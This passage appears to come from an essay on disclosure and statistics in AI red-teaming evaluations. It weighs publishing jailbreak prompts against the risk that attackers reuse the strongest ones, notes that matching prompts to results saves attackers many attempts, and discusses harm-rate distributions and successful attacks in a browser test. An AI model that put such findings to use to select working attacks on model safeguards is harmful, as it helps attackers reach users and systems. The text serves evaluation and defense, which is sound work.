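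Publishing the text of the prompts is riskier. Anyone could use the eight strongest prompts in the example as attacks. The developer could also train the model to refuse those exact prompts, which would ruin the set for later comparisons. But outsiders need some of the text to check whether the prompts are harmful and the verdicts are right. A reasonable compromise is to publish a random sample of the weaker prompts, give the full set to an independent evaluator, and release the strongest prompts only after the developer has fixed the weakness.

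If the prompts are already public, matching them to their results saves an attacker from testing them to find the ones that work, which could take up to 10,000 attempts in the example. The saving is modest if anyone can query the model cheaply, but larger if the developer bans accounts that send many harmful requests.

Detailed counts also help readers check claims about a test. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) states that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the older model that its safeguards fall back on. This is too broad, because older models accounted for only 21 of the 29 successes in the browser test.

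Estimating a distribution takes more work than estimating an average, mainly because each prompt has to be tried repeatedly. For some purposes the average is enough. If many users each send a different prompt once, the expected number of harmful answers is the number of prompts times the harm rate, whatever the shape of F. A company estimating how many harmful answers its moderators will have to handle can therefore use every attempt on a new prompt. The average is also enough if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and the judge is consistent, because every p is then 0 or 1 and the harm rate determines F.
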